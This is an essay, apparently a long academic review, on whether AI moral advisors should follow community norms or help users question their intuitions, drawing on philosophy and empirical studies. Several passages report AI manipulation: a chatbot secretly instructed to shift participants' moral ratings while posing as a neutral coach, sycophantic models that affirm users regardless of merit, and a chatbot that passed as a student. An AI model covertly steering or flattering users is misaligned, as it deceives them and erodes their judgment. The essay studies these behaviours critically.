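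If the town would shun the woman for using a care home, a machine that repeats the town's verdict adds to the pressure on her. But in a community that treats her as an equal, knowing what people expect may help her explain herself and ask for help. A machine that helps her step back from her intuitions could lead her to talk to her father and brother, or it could replace those conversations. On the stronger view of autonomy, even excellent questions won't make her autonomous if her neighbours will punish her for acting on the answers.

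The accounts can also conflict over a single decision. Suppose she reflects for a month, decides wholeheartedly to keep her father at home, and would not change her mind even if he begged to leave. On the reflective-endorsement account, the decision is her own because she stands by it. It fails the reasons-responsiveness test because she would ignore his pleas, which may be the most important reason. On a relational account, whether the decision is her own depends on whether she could have decided otherwise without losing her place in the town. A developer's promise that a chatbot respects users' autonomy is therefore vague unless the developer specifies which account it refers to.

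### Relying on a machine's verdict

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman only that moving her father would be wrong, and she believes it because the chatbot said so. Accepting a moral claim on someone else's word, without understanding the reasons for it, is called moral deference. The philosopher Alison Hills is a leading critic of moral deference, and her view suggests the following argument against machines that give verdicts.

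1. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. She can do this only if she grasps those reasons.
3. A bare verdict does not convey them.
4. So someone who acts on a bare verdict does not fully act well, even if the verdict is correct.

Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Landes and colleagues, who draw on her work, illustrate the difference with the fall of Constantinople. Someone can memorise facts about it without seeing how they are related, and a historian can give her the facts but can't make the connections for her. Understanding matters in ethics partly because it helps people with new cases. If the woman knows only that it would be wrong to move her father, she won't know what to do when her aunt falls ill next year. She also couldn't explain her decision to her family, just as she couldn't if she had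 relied on a program's prediction of it.

Landes and colleagues give two further reasons against deference. One is Iskra Fileva's argument that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgment. Someone who leaves the thinking to others benefits from their efforts without contributing, and a community is more likely to discover its mistakes if its members question their authorities. This argument poses a difficulty for tracking, which needs people to keep making their own judgments.

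The other comes from virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character as well as right action. Robert Howell argues that a person who acts on moral advice may do what a virtuous person would do without developing the virtue. He also finds something insincere in acting this way. Someone who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend said it was right does not yet appreciate what was wrong with eating meat.

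In a 2012 article, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral testimony, which means telling someone what is right or wrong, is no more problematic than testimony about other matters. People often ask friends for moral advice, sometimes because they have good reason to distrust their own judgment. The woman is exhausted and would benefit from moving her father, so she might well suspect her reasoning is biased. Relying on a level-headed friend could be more responsible than relying on herself. If the friend is right and she acts on the advice because she wants to do what is right, it seems harsh to say she has acted badly.

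Hills's argument is compatible with this example, because Hills claims only that the woman's action lacks something, not that she should have ignored her friend. Deference may be the best choice when the stakes are high and she has little time. But Sliwa's defence supports tracking less than it may appear to, because it applies to advisors who tend to be right about morality, whereas a tracking machine is reliable about what people in the town think. To treat the machine like a wise friend, the woman also needs a reason to believe that the townspeople tend to be right about morality, which is doubtful given their shared upbringing.

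A bare verdict does not convey reasons, but a machine can give them too. This is harder for a tracking machine, because if its verdict came from a survey, the honest explanation is that most people in the town agree with it. The machine could also write a paragraph about gratitude and family duty, but those considerations would not have determined the verdict. The woman might still learn something by judging the paragraph for herself, and then she would no longer be deferring to the machine.

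### Inspiration without authority

This possibility is central to Landes and colleagues' proposal. They distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. In their example, a man can tell his friend that it is raining, so that her belief depends on his word, or he can point at the window and let her see the rain for herself. She ends up with the same belief either way, but if he turns out to be a liar, she loses her grounds for it only in the first case.

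The source of inspiration doesn't even need to be competent. In another of their examples, two colleagues have a running joke that each has messed up the statistics in their latest paper. One of them, a biologist, hears the joke while writing up her results, thinks back to her analysis and finds a real mistake. She learned from a remark she knew was not serious. Similarly, a user could learn from a chatbot's remark about her brother even if the chatbot has no beliefs and no moral expertise.

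Landes and colleagues therefore want designers to build inspiration machines, which help users make up their own minds, rather than authority machines, which issue advice for users to follow. They think Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant is the most promising design, but they don't think asking questions is enough. A question like "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" can work as a command. A statement can also prompt reflection. If a machine tells a user that eating steak is right because it will give her the most pleasure, she might recognize her own reasoning and reject it. The distinction between the two kinds of machine depends on whether the user treats the output as something to consider or something to obey.

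Designers can influence this attitude but can't control it. Landes and colleagues mention American lawyers who filed legal briefs written by chatbots without checking them. They also admit that a machine that makes people think harder goes against the usual expectation that an assistant will make life easier. Yet a machine with no credibility would fail too. The biologist laughs when the joking colleague asks whether she ran the right tests, but she goes and checks when a colleague with training in statistics asks the same question. An inspiration machine needs enough credibility to make her check her work, but not so much that she simply accepts what it says.

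This seems right, but it means that inspiration involves a little deference about which questions to ask. The woman spends her evening thinking about her brother because she trusts the chatbot to ask about things that matter, though she judges the answer for herself.

Landes and colleagues also rely mainly on philosophical argument. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motivation to do what they ought to do, and argue that understanding improves this motivation but deference does not. They report no experiments testing whether talking to a questioning chatbot makes people better motivated.

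### Distancing influences people too

If deference to a machine threatens autonomy, a machine that weakens someone's inherited convictions may threaten it too. The woman's belief about what daughters owe their fathers connects her to her mother and grandmother. A chatbot that spends an hour questioning that belief could weaken it, and perhaps the connection, although she came only for advice about a care home.

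A defender of distancing can point out that her town influenced her too, at an age when she couldn't object. Leaving the belief alone would only leave that earlier influence in place. Influence also doesn't always threaten autonomy. A friend who shows her an inspection report influences her and helps her decide. These replies are good as long as the chatbot gives her things to consider without steering her toward a particular result, but a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot is steering her.

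Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that did have one. Their 53 participants, whose average age was about 23, read eight descriptions of questionable conduct, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, or a judge taking a case in which his friend is the defendant. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same conduct again. Forty-seven of them gave ratings again about two weeks later.

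In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the conduct with the participant and was secretly instructed to change their rating of it. It tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it chose a direction at random if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot chatted about subjects such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The average ratings were as follows.

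| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 participants) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 participants) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 participants) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The low ratings rose by one and a quarter points in five minutes, and the high ones fell by half a point. The further changes over the next two weeks were small enough to be due to chance, although Teng and colleagues write that the effects strengthened. Participants' views about how severely to punish the conduct changed less and not consistently.

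The design has an important weakness because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move there on their own. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 on a bad day may well give him a 7 the next time. Averaging all the neutral ratings together hides this regression to the mean, because falls in the high ratings offset rises in the low ones.

To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change did. This makes the immediate effect hard to explain as regression.

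The two-week result is less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings from neutral rounds fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. The conversation may have partly brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. Comparing the first ratings directly with those at follow-up, matched for how high they started, would show how much of the difference remained, but the researchers do not report this comparison.

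The comparison with small talk doesn't rule out that anyone who spends five minutes thinking about a teacher and a ruler might become less extreme about it, whichever way the chatbot argues. An experiment could test this by having the chatbot sometimes push ratings away from the middle, or by including a discussion of the same conduct without any hidden goal. The second comparison would be especially useful to supporters of distancing, because such a discussion would be close to what they propose.

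The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to ask about the user's reasons, avoid judging, and present considerations through questions and comparisons. To lower a rating, it was to bring up matters such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under; to raise one, it was to bring up foreseeable harm or people the conduct affected. It was never to reveal which way it was trying to move the rating. To a user, it would look very much like a Socratic assistant.

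Participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but these ratings are only indirect evidence, because people can notice that someone is steering them and still like the conversation.

The three accounts of autonomy have different implications for these participants. On the reflective-endorsement account, their new ratings are their own if they would stand by them on reflection. On the reasons-responsiveness account, raising relevant considerations counts in the chatbot's favour, but raising only those on one side counts against it. The chatbot's influence would be most objectionable on a relational account, because someone else was secretly managing what the participants thought.

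One way to distinguish distancing from this kind of persuasion is to ask whether a user would keep her new judgment after reading the chatbot's instructions. If Teng and colleagues' participants had read them, they would have discovered that the direction of the argument depended only on whether their first rating was above or below 5. They would then have had a debunking argument against their change of mind, because that rating threshold has nothing to do with how wrong the conduct was. The instructions for a genuine distancing machine should give users no such reason for doubt.

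Warning users about an AI's bias may not protect them from it. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which AI writing assistants with a built-in slant shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. A developer who wants users to think for themselves therefore has to avoid the slant and disclose any that remains.

### Why sycophancy serves neither aim

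An AI system is sycophantic if it tends to affirm the user's view or conduct regardless of its merits. Suppose the woman's brother asks a chatbot whether he is right to leave their father's care to her, and it tells him that he is entitled to put his own life first. The next day she complains about him to the same chatbot, and it tells her that he is being selfish. The chatbot has repeated each sibling's own view with more confidence, which does not help either of them step back from an intuition. It has not followed the town's view either, because it gave opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

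This kind of affirmation seems to be common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the replies of 11 leading AI models with human ones. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation, deception or other harm to a relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. So a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings has an incentive to make it more sycophantic, even if their relationships suffer.

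The human replies are a useful standard, but they show only what people usually say, as a consensus on an internet forum does, and people may be too harsh or too polite with a stranger. If developers reduced sycophancy by training a chatbot to affirm users exactly as often as other people do, they would be training it to track those people's judgments. In the slave-holding society imagined earlier, a chatbot that agreed with someone who doubted slavery would count as sycophantic by this standard, because most people would have told him he was wrong.

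The experiments don't depend on that comparison, since they measure what happened to the people who received the replies. They suggest that repairing a conflict is usually good. Someone who has left a violent partner may be right to refuse to reconcile, but most of the quarrels that people bring to a study are probably different.

Sycophancy also raises a problem for the reflective-endorsement account. A user who feels surer that he was right may endorse his conduct more firmly, which on this account would seem to make it more fully his own. On the reasons-responsiveness account he has become less autonomous, because he is now less likely to notice a good reason to apologise. He is also less autonomous on a relational account if he loses contact with someone who would have pointed out that reason. Defenders of reflective endorsement can reply that agreeing with flattery isn't really reflection,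 but they then have to explain what real reflection involves, probably by referring to reasons.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without anyone noticing if its users hold typical views. When a user who shares the town's opinion asks about care homes, a sycophantic chatbot gives the same answer as one that tracks the town's opinion. Developers can tell them apart only by having people with opposite views ask the same question.

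Value mirroring is related to sycophancy but is not always a fault. A chatbot mirrors a user's values when it picks up what matters to her and answers in those terms. If the woman writes about family duty, it might discuss what duty requires and leave out her career. This can be respectful, and it makes the advice easier for her to use. But the values she happened to mention first may determine the whole conversation. If she had begun by describing how tired she was, the same chatbot might have talked about self-care.

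Some philosophers want to use mirroring to help people reflect. Landes and colleagues describe a proposal called iSAGE, a language model that developers would train further on one person's moral views and past decisions, to help her know herself better. It could remind the woman that last year she told a friend in the same situation not to feel guilty. That reminder would both mirror her values and challenge her. Landes and colleagues also warn that people tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's, so they may trust a machine too readily if it has their values built in. They make this point about other advisors, but it seems to apply to iSAGE too. The woman may accept its guess about what she would say as the final answer about what she should do.

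### Who trusts moral advice from a machine?

The evidence suggests that people say they don't trust machines on moral questions, but become more willing to trust them when they see the advice. This is a reason to take worries about deference seriously.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked GPT-4 to answer 20 letters from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah responds to readers' dilemmas. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as a model so that the style would be similar. In a 2023 pilot study, people who did not know which answer was which found the AI's more useful in 57% of comparisons. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time. Business students and a small panel of academics and clergy also chose it slightly more than half the time, but those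 results could have been due to chance.

The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. One group saw only the letters and said whether they would want advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters. Another group read both answers with labels showing who had written them, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

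The difference between the last two groups shows that some people rated the advice lower just because it came from an AI. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, they asked the first group whose advice they wanted and the others which advice was more useful. The wording may account for part of the rise, since someone can find a chatbot's answer useful and still prefer to take moral advice from a person.

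For four of the letters, participants favoured the AI less after seeing its answer. These letters tended to be less emotional. One, for example, was about whether someone may move other people's unattended beach gear. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while the AI's answers were more abstract. Four letters can't establish much, but they suggest a difficulty for distancing, since people may simply want an answer when a question doesn't trouble them deeply.

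Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could show AI advice beside human advice and let people consider the arguments before learning the source. They recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. A short delay may help people judge an argument on its merits. Never revealing the source would be worse, because the source can be a good reason to discount a verdict, especially for someone who can't check the reasoning.

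Other researchers have obtained similar ratings with a later model, GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the same column, and GPT-4o did better than Appiah on almost every measure. When the Wharton researchers wrote to Appiah, he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training, Terwiesch told Penn Today. If he is right, readers may like the advice partly because it is close to what people like them already think. High ratings would then be evidence that the model tracks society's moral preferences, but wouldn't show that its advice is wise.

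People are more suspicious when they have less information. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, participants read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding everyone in a cellar. An advisor then gave a recommendation with a short justification. When the advisor was an AI, participants trusted it less than a human who gave the same advice, were less willing to rely on it in future, and put more blame on anyone who followed it. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were less confident that they would agree with the advisor next time if it was an AI than if it was a human.

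Participants generally distrusted advisors, human or artificial, who gave the utilitarian answer, which was to kill one person as a means of saving others because this produces the best total result. Participants trusted advisors more when they agreed with the advice, but this did not fully explain the distrust. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. In the last study, where four unnamed advisors judged three versions of a dilemma, 48.5% of participants picked the one who always gave the utilitarian answer as the most likely to be an AI.

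That study also has a discouraging result for anyone who wants an advisor to respond to reasons. One advisor opposed killing one person to save five but accepted it to save a thousand. Participants placed more trust in another advisor that opposed it every time. They seem to have valued firmness over sensitivity to what was at stake, although many may believe that such a killing is wrong whatever the numbers. Myers and Everett warn that developers who want users' trust could be tempted to build advisors that give agreeable advice instead of good advice, and don't want moral advisors to become "AI-powered sycophants".

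People can also be influenced by an advisor they say they distrust. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, who showed people ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem. People found sacrificing one person to save others more or less acceptable depending on which advice they saw, and it made no difference whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human advisor. So the woman could say in a survey that she would never take moral advice from a machine, and still think differently about her father after talking to one.

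Machines may still have one useful role despite people's distrust of them. In their second study, once Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own views, recommending harm for the greater good reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI ones. They suggest that an AI could therefore raise options that people are reluctant to mention for fear of being judged. In the woman's town, a friend who brings up care homes may seem heartless. A chatbot has no reputation to protect, so it could mention the option and leave her to decide what she thinks of it.

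## What each aim does to moral education

Suppose the woman who asked about the care home has a nine-year-old daughter whose school is considering buying a chatbot tutor for its lessons on right and wrong. Whether the school should choose a tracking tutor or a distancing one depends partly on what moral education is for. Sociology, psychology and philosophy have each produced an influential answer to that question.

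### What moral education is for

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim lectured on moral education to future schoolteachers in the early 1900s. He thought a society holds together only if its members accept common rules and feel attached to the group, and that schools have to pass on both. A tracking tutor would serve part of this purpose, because it would know the town's rules and teach every child the same ones. But Durkheim also wanted pupils to understand the reasons for the rules so that they would follow them willingly, and a survey doesn't supply those reasons. He expected children to become attached to a group by belonging to one, such as a school class, which a chatbot that talks to each child alone doesn't provide.

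The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg was more interested in children's reasons than in their verdicts. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Young children tend to ask whether he will go to prison. Older ones ask what a good husband would do or what the law requires, and some adults ask what principles any fair law would have to respect. Kohlberg divided this development into six stages that people go through in order, without going back, as Mann (1979) explains in *Relationships Between Personality Needs and Moral Development in College Students*.

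For Kohlberg, education should help pupils move to a higher stage of moral reasoning, often by discussing dilemmas with one another. That favours distancing, because "most people here think so" is a reason pupils are supposed to outgrow. But a tutor built on Kohlberg's stages wouldn't be neutral. Critics have long complained that the highest stages describe the outlook of liberal Westerners, and such a tutor might treat the girl's loyalty to her grandfather as immaturity, which it need not be.

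Aristotle thought people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. Yang (2026) adds in *Against Moral Deference* that good character in Aristotle's sense includes taking pleasure and pain in the right things. A girl who visits her grandfather every Sunday may begin to enjoy his company and notice when he is lonely, without anyone giving her a theory of family duty. No chatbot can make those visits for her. A tracking tutor could remind her to practise the habits her town admires, but practice will also strengthen any that are bad. Aristotle also thought people need practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. A questioning tutor could help the girl develop this once she has some experience to think about.

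### Why shared norms may have to come first

A child needs to have moral intuitions before she can step back from them. Before the girl can ask whether her mother owes her grandfather care at home, she has to know what it means to owe somebody something. She learns this by keeping promises, returning what she has borrowed and hearing people complain when she doesn't. In the 1960s the British philosopher R. S. Peters called this a paradox of moral education, because adults want children to act on reasons but have to give them habits before they can appreciate the reasons. Kohlberg and Aristotle would agree about the order. In Kohlberg's sequence, people reason from shared expectations before they reason from principles that might overturn them. Aristotle thought that lectures on ethics were wasted on listeners without good habits.

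This is a good argument for starting with norms, but a weak one for starting with whatever most people in one town believe. To understand moral questions at all, children mostly need norms that nearly every society teaches, such as keeping promises and not hurting people for fun. The girl could learn these without learning that nursing is a daughter's job.

The argument also doesn't show that children must learn the norms before they question them. Small children often ask "why", and a parent who answers "because your brother was hoping for a turn too" teaches a norm and a reason for it at the same time. A tutor could do the same, and tell pupils which rules people disagree about. If it taught the custom about daughters as firmly as the rule against hitting, it would make later questioning harder.

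### Lara's case for a machine teacher

Lara compares a Socratic assistant with a human teacher who uses the same method of questioning. The teacher is trained in philosophy, speaks well, and can consult the same databases as the assistant.

1. Moral education should strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves.
2. A teacher does this best by questioning learners' reasons without favouring particular values.
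3. A machine could do this better than a human teacher.
4. So a machine could give people a better moral education than a human teacher.

Lara supports the first premise by criticising other ways of improving people, such as some philosophers' proposal to make them more altruistic by changing their biology. Lara objects that this treats people as passive recipients, because it changes their motives without involving their judgment, and may leave them with motives that don't fit the rest of their lives. Some patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains became depressed because they felt alienated from their new selves. For Lara, deciding for oneself means endorsing one's values on reflection and having the confidence and self-control to act on them. A follower of Durkheim could accept all this and still object that schools must also produce people who can live together.

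One objection to the neutrality in the second premise is that the machine would train clever arguers who can defend anything. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to be consistent, define their terms and get their facts right. That is probably true, but a well-informed slave owner might still meet those standards. He would fail Lara's further requirement that moral values be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone equally. To help learners take this standpoint, the assistant would use virtual reality to show them a situation from another person's position. This seems sensible to teach, but it isn't neutral. Someone who thinks morality begins with special duties to one's own parents would object that it favors a rival moral view.

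Most of the comparison concerns the third premise. The machine would process information faster than a human teacher and never tire. Lara expects it to be expensive at first and then get cheaper, as mobile phones did, and suggests governments could subsidise it. People could then use it at any hour and in their own language.

Lara conceded in 2021 that human teachers still had the advantage in conversation, because machines missed nuances and made dialogue slow. This now looks out of date. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), students joined short online discussions with a chatbot that posed as another student, and fewer than three in ten recognised it as an AI.

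Lara also expects a machine to be more neutral because it lacks the biased emotions that evolution gave humans. But language models learn from what people write. Jon Rueda, a philosopher at Lara's university who also defends the Socratic assistant, warns in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that AI could amplify human biases as well as reproduce them.

Lara requires several precautions to protect the learner's independence. The machine should train only people's reasoning and should not work directly on their emotions. It should not have a human or animal shape or imitate the learner's moods, because people become attached to companion robots. Learners should be able to pause the conversation and ask where the machine's information comes from and why they should trust the source. A typical commercial chatbot, which is friendly and often affirms whatever its user has done,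 would not meet these conditions.

A machine this cold might put learners off. Lara replies that people got used to talking on the telephone and shopping online, and that shy or irritable people may find a machine easier to talk to than a teacher.

The claim about motivation is harder to accept. Lara argues that people are more likely to act on conclusions they have worked for. This is plausible, but it applies to human and machine teachers alike. Lara expects the machine to do better because learners would find its remarks more reliable. Yet Myers and Everett found that people trusted an AI moral advisor less than a human who gave the same advice. If learners do trust the machine more, they will also be more tempted to accept its hints without thinking, which the method was meant to prevent. A human teacher can also set an example. Pupils can see whether she keeps her promises and apologises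 when she is wrong, and for an Aristotelian this may teach them more than her questions do.

Lara offers this comparison as an argument about what such a machine could do, not as the result of a trial. The machine's main advantage is probably its availability. Few children have a patient philosopher to ask them questions, so a school that turns down the machine may leave its pupils with no one to do so.

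### Should children use one?

The method is demanding for learners, who often have to give up their first answer. Lara concedes that Socrates' partners were often tense and hostile, and that the people willing to use the method will be those who already see some point in examining their lives. Adults who dislike it can close the program, but pupils usually can't walk out of a lesson. In the conclusion, Lara asks educators to ensure that learners participate actively "at least at an advanced age", but doesn't specify the age.

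Rueda is more explicit about children. He told Nautilus that adults should be more protective of them because they are still developing their autonomy, and should avoid technologies that might narrow it. But he also said that children already use technologies that manipulate them and shape their preferences, and that it would be good to give them tools that improve their moral abilities.

Both points seem right, and they suggest treating a tutor for children differently from one for adults. The girl is less likely than her mother to notice when a series of questions is leading her somewhere, and she has fewer settled convictions to test the machine's suggestions against. But she will hear the town's view of daughters at home and in the playground whatever the school buys, so she may need the questions more. A school could use the tutor in class, where a teacher hears what it asks and pupils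 can disagree with the machine and with each other. That would also give them the group Durkheim thought they needed.

### Losing the skill of judgment

If people become good at moral judgment by practising it, someone who leaves her decisions to a machine will get less practice and may lose the skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She has also argued that looking after other people helps carers develop virtues such as empathy, so people who hand the work over to robots may miss a chance to develop them. The same argument applies to people who hand the work over to care homes, although exhausted carers may not develop much empathy.

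Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, explains how this loss could become permanent. She accepts that people rely on habits and authorities, since they can't think everything through afresh. She borrows the philosopher William James's term for a short rest from moral effort, a "moral holiday". But a machine that can always supply a verdict could make the holiday endless, and people's "moral muscles" would waste away. By the time they needed to question a social practice, they might no longer be able to.

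Her account of habit makes this more plausible. A pattern of behaviour becomes a habit, she argues, only when it takes effort to bring it back to conscious attention. Someone who always asks a chatbot what to do may therefore stop noticing that she is leaving the decision to it. Habits also make people capable of surprise, because they give people expectations that can be upset. A woman who has always assumed that daughters do the nursing might be surprised to meet a son who gave up his job to do it, and start to wonder about the custom.

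Delacroix wants decision-support systems to produce such surprises regularly, which is close to distancing. Like Talat and colleagues, she worries that machines that learn their values from people would entrench the status quo.

Deskilling is therefore mainly a problem for machines that give verdicts, as most tracking machines do, though questioning machines can cause some too. If the tutor always points out that the girl's uncle could help too, she practises answering the question but not noticing it herself, which is harder. A good tutor would ask fewer questions as the girl improved.

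*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of answers to two critics of moral machines, includes several replies to the argument. Adam Poulsen compares the worry with Socrates' prediction that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. He adds that people will need moral reasoning as long as they deal with each other. Erica Neely doubts that people will outsource all their moral decisions, since they don't outsource all their arithmetic to calculators. These are fair replies to the claim that moral judgment will disappear, but they are less reassuring about partial loss. People who use calculators for all difficult sums may well get worse at them, even if they still add up small bills in their heads.

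Susan and Michael Anderson, who build machines that follow ethical principles, object that people do terrible things to each other while they slowly gain moral understanding through practice. The Andersons think machines that behave better than most humans could serve as role models and speed up this learning. If the girl's mother makes the wrong decision about the care home, her father will suffer, and he might reasonably wish she had got help.

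This is a strong reason not to let beginners practise on serious cases without help, but pupils can make their early mistakes on invented cases, as pilots do in simulators. People would also still need skill under the Andersons' own policy, which would not let machines act alone where people disagree about what is right. Humans would have to make those decisions, and they would have had less practice if machines had been handling the easier ones.

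Yang offers another defense of machines in reply to the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman. They worry that even an unbiased AI would harm people by making decisions for them, because exercising practical wisdom is part of living well. Yang answers that people won't hand over enough moral decisions to cause this harm, because machines can't bear responsibility for those decisions.

The argument draws on Aristotle's view that an agent is responsible only if it acts voluntarily and knows what it is doing. Yang thinks a very advanced machine could meet the first condition by deliberating about how to achieve its goals, but would fail the second because knowing what matters morally in a situation takes properly formed emotions. People grasp that someone's suffering matters partly because that suffering pains them. Since a machine can't be responsible for a decision, humans have to stay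 involved, and discussing the options with it gives them practice.

Even if Yang is right that people should stay involved, they may not. The American lawyers who filed briefs written by chatbots were responsible for them and still didn't check them. Responsibility encourages thought only when people expect someone to ask for their reasons. A parent or teacher could ask the girl for hers, and a school that used a tutor would need to make sure somebody did.

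### What studies of teaching have measured

Researchers have tested whether moral teaching improves people's scores on reasoning tests, changes what they do, or changes how they talk about moral questions. Teaching that does one of these doesn't necessarily do the others. A survey cited in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it at about the same rate.

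Much of the research on reasoning uses the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Kohlberg's theory. People read dilemmas like the one about Heinz and rate the importance of considerations such as whether the law would allow the theft. They score higher if they prioritize considerations from Kohlberg's highest stages.

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of educational programmes that used this test. The participants ranged from schoolchildren to adults, and the programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas raised scores modestly, as did those aimed at general psychological development. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. Every age group improved, but people aged 24 and over gained more than younger people.

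This is fairly good evidence that discussion can change how people rank moral considerations. The age difference also somewhat supports Lara's focus on older learners, though the adults may have joined different programmes or been keener to take part. But the test measures progress towards Kohlberg's idea of good reasoning, so anyone who rejects that idea can accept the results without calling the change an improvement. Rest was also reviewing studies that used his own test. A higher score shows that someone recognises a certain kind of reason in a questionnaire, but she may still not think of it when her grandfather needs help.

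Evidence about conduct is scarcer. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the available studies in a draft also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Two measured honesty in laboratories and two had data on donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought there were too few studies to draw a conclusion.

The much larger 2020 study divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and the other read one about giving to charity. Each group could watch a related video and then had a single 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected students who had discussed meat to buy less of it, whereas Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

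About a week later, students could fill in an anonymous questionnaire, which gave 1,032 usable replies. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and looked at purchases of at least $4.99.

| Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed meat | 52% | 45% | 43% |
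| Discussed charity | 52% | 52% | 29% |

A fall of seven percentage points is striking after one reading and one discussion, especially because it appeared in students' purchases and not just in what they reported. But the researchers couldn't assign students to groups strictly at random, and they hadn't planned the receipt analysis in advance because they didn't know they would get the receipts. They also gave students restaurant vouchers to track their choices, but too few students used them to show any effect.

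It is also unclear what changed the students' behaviour. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach. Vegetarians led every meat discussion, and some told students about their own diets. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that this kind of social influence mattered most, then the video, then the arguments. His co-authors think reason may have played a larger part. The researcher Strohminger told the magazine that if the effect was real, another nudge might reverse it.

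In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss the same article, and showed half of them a video of factory farms. This design can separate the effect of the video from that of the lesson, but not the effect of the argument from the influence of classmates and teachers, since every student had both.

Meat purchases don't show whether a lesson helped students step back from their moral intuitions. Some students may have bought less meat because they copied a teacher they admired, without necessarily examining an intuition. Others may have examined theirs carefully and gone on eating meat, and they would be counted as unaffected. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. Researchers can't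 use purchases in the same way to judge a lesson on care homes, because good reflection could lead one family to choose a home and another to reject it.

Jin and colleagues, from Monash and Tsinghua universities, ran a chatbot experiment that measured what students wrote about a moral dilemma. They recruited 217 university students online rather than running the trial in a classroom. The dilemma involved a driverless car that could sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, protect its passenger, or choose at random. Each student wrote down a choice and the reasons for it, discussed the case in writing for ten minutes, and then answered again.

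Some groups had three students. In the others, two students talked to a GPT-5 chatbot without knowing it was a chatbot. One version of the chatbot was warm and looked for agreement, while another questioned ideas and raised alternatives. Two trained coders then classified the students' claims. A claim such as "it should swerve" counted as simple, but adding a reason or a limit improved the student's score.

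With the supportive chatbot, students gave reasons or limits for 86% of their claims on average, compared with 76% in the all-human groups. The sceptical chatbot made no detectable difference, at 77%, but students in its groups used more words about care and harm than the all-human groups did. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader moral thinking, but such words were already the most common kind of moral language in every group. Discussions with either chatbot stayed closer to their topic than all-human discussions did.

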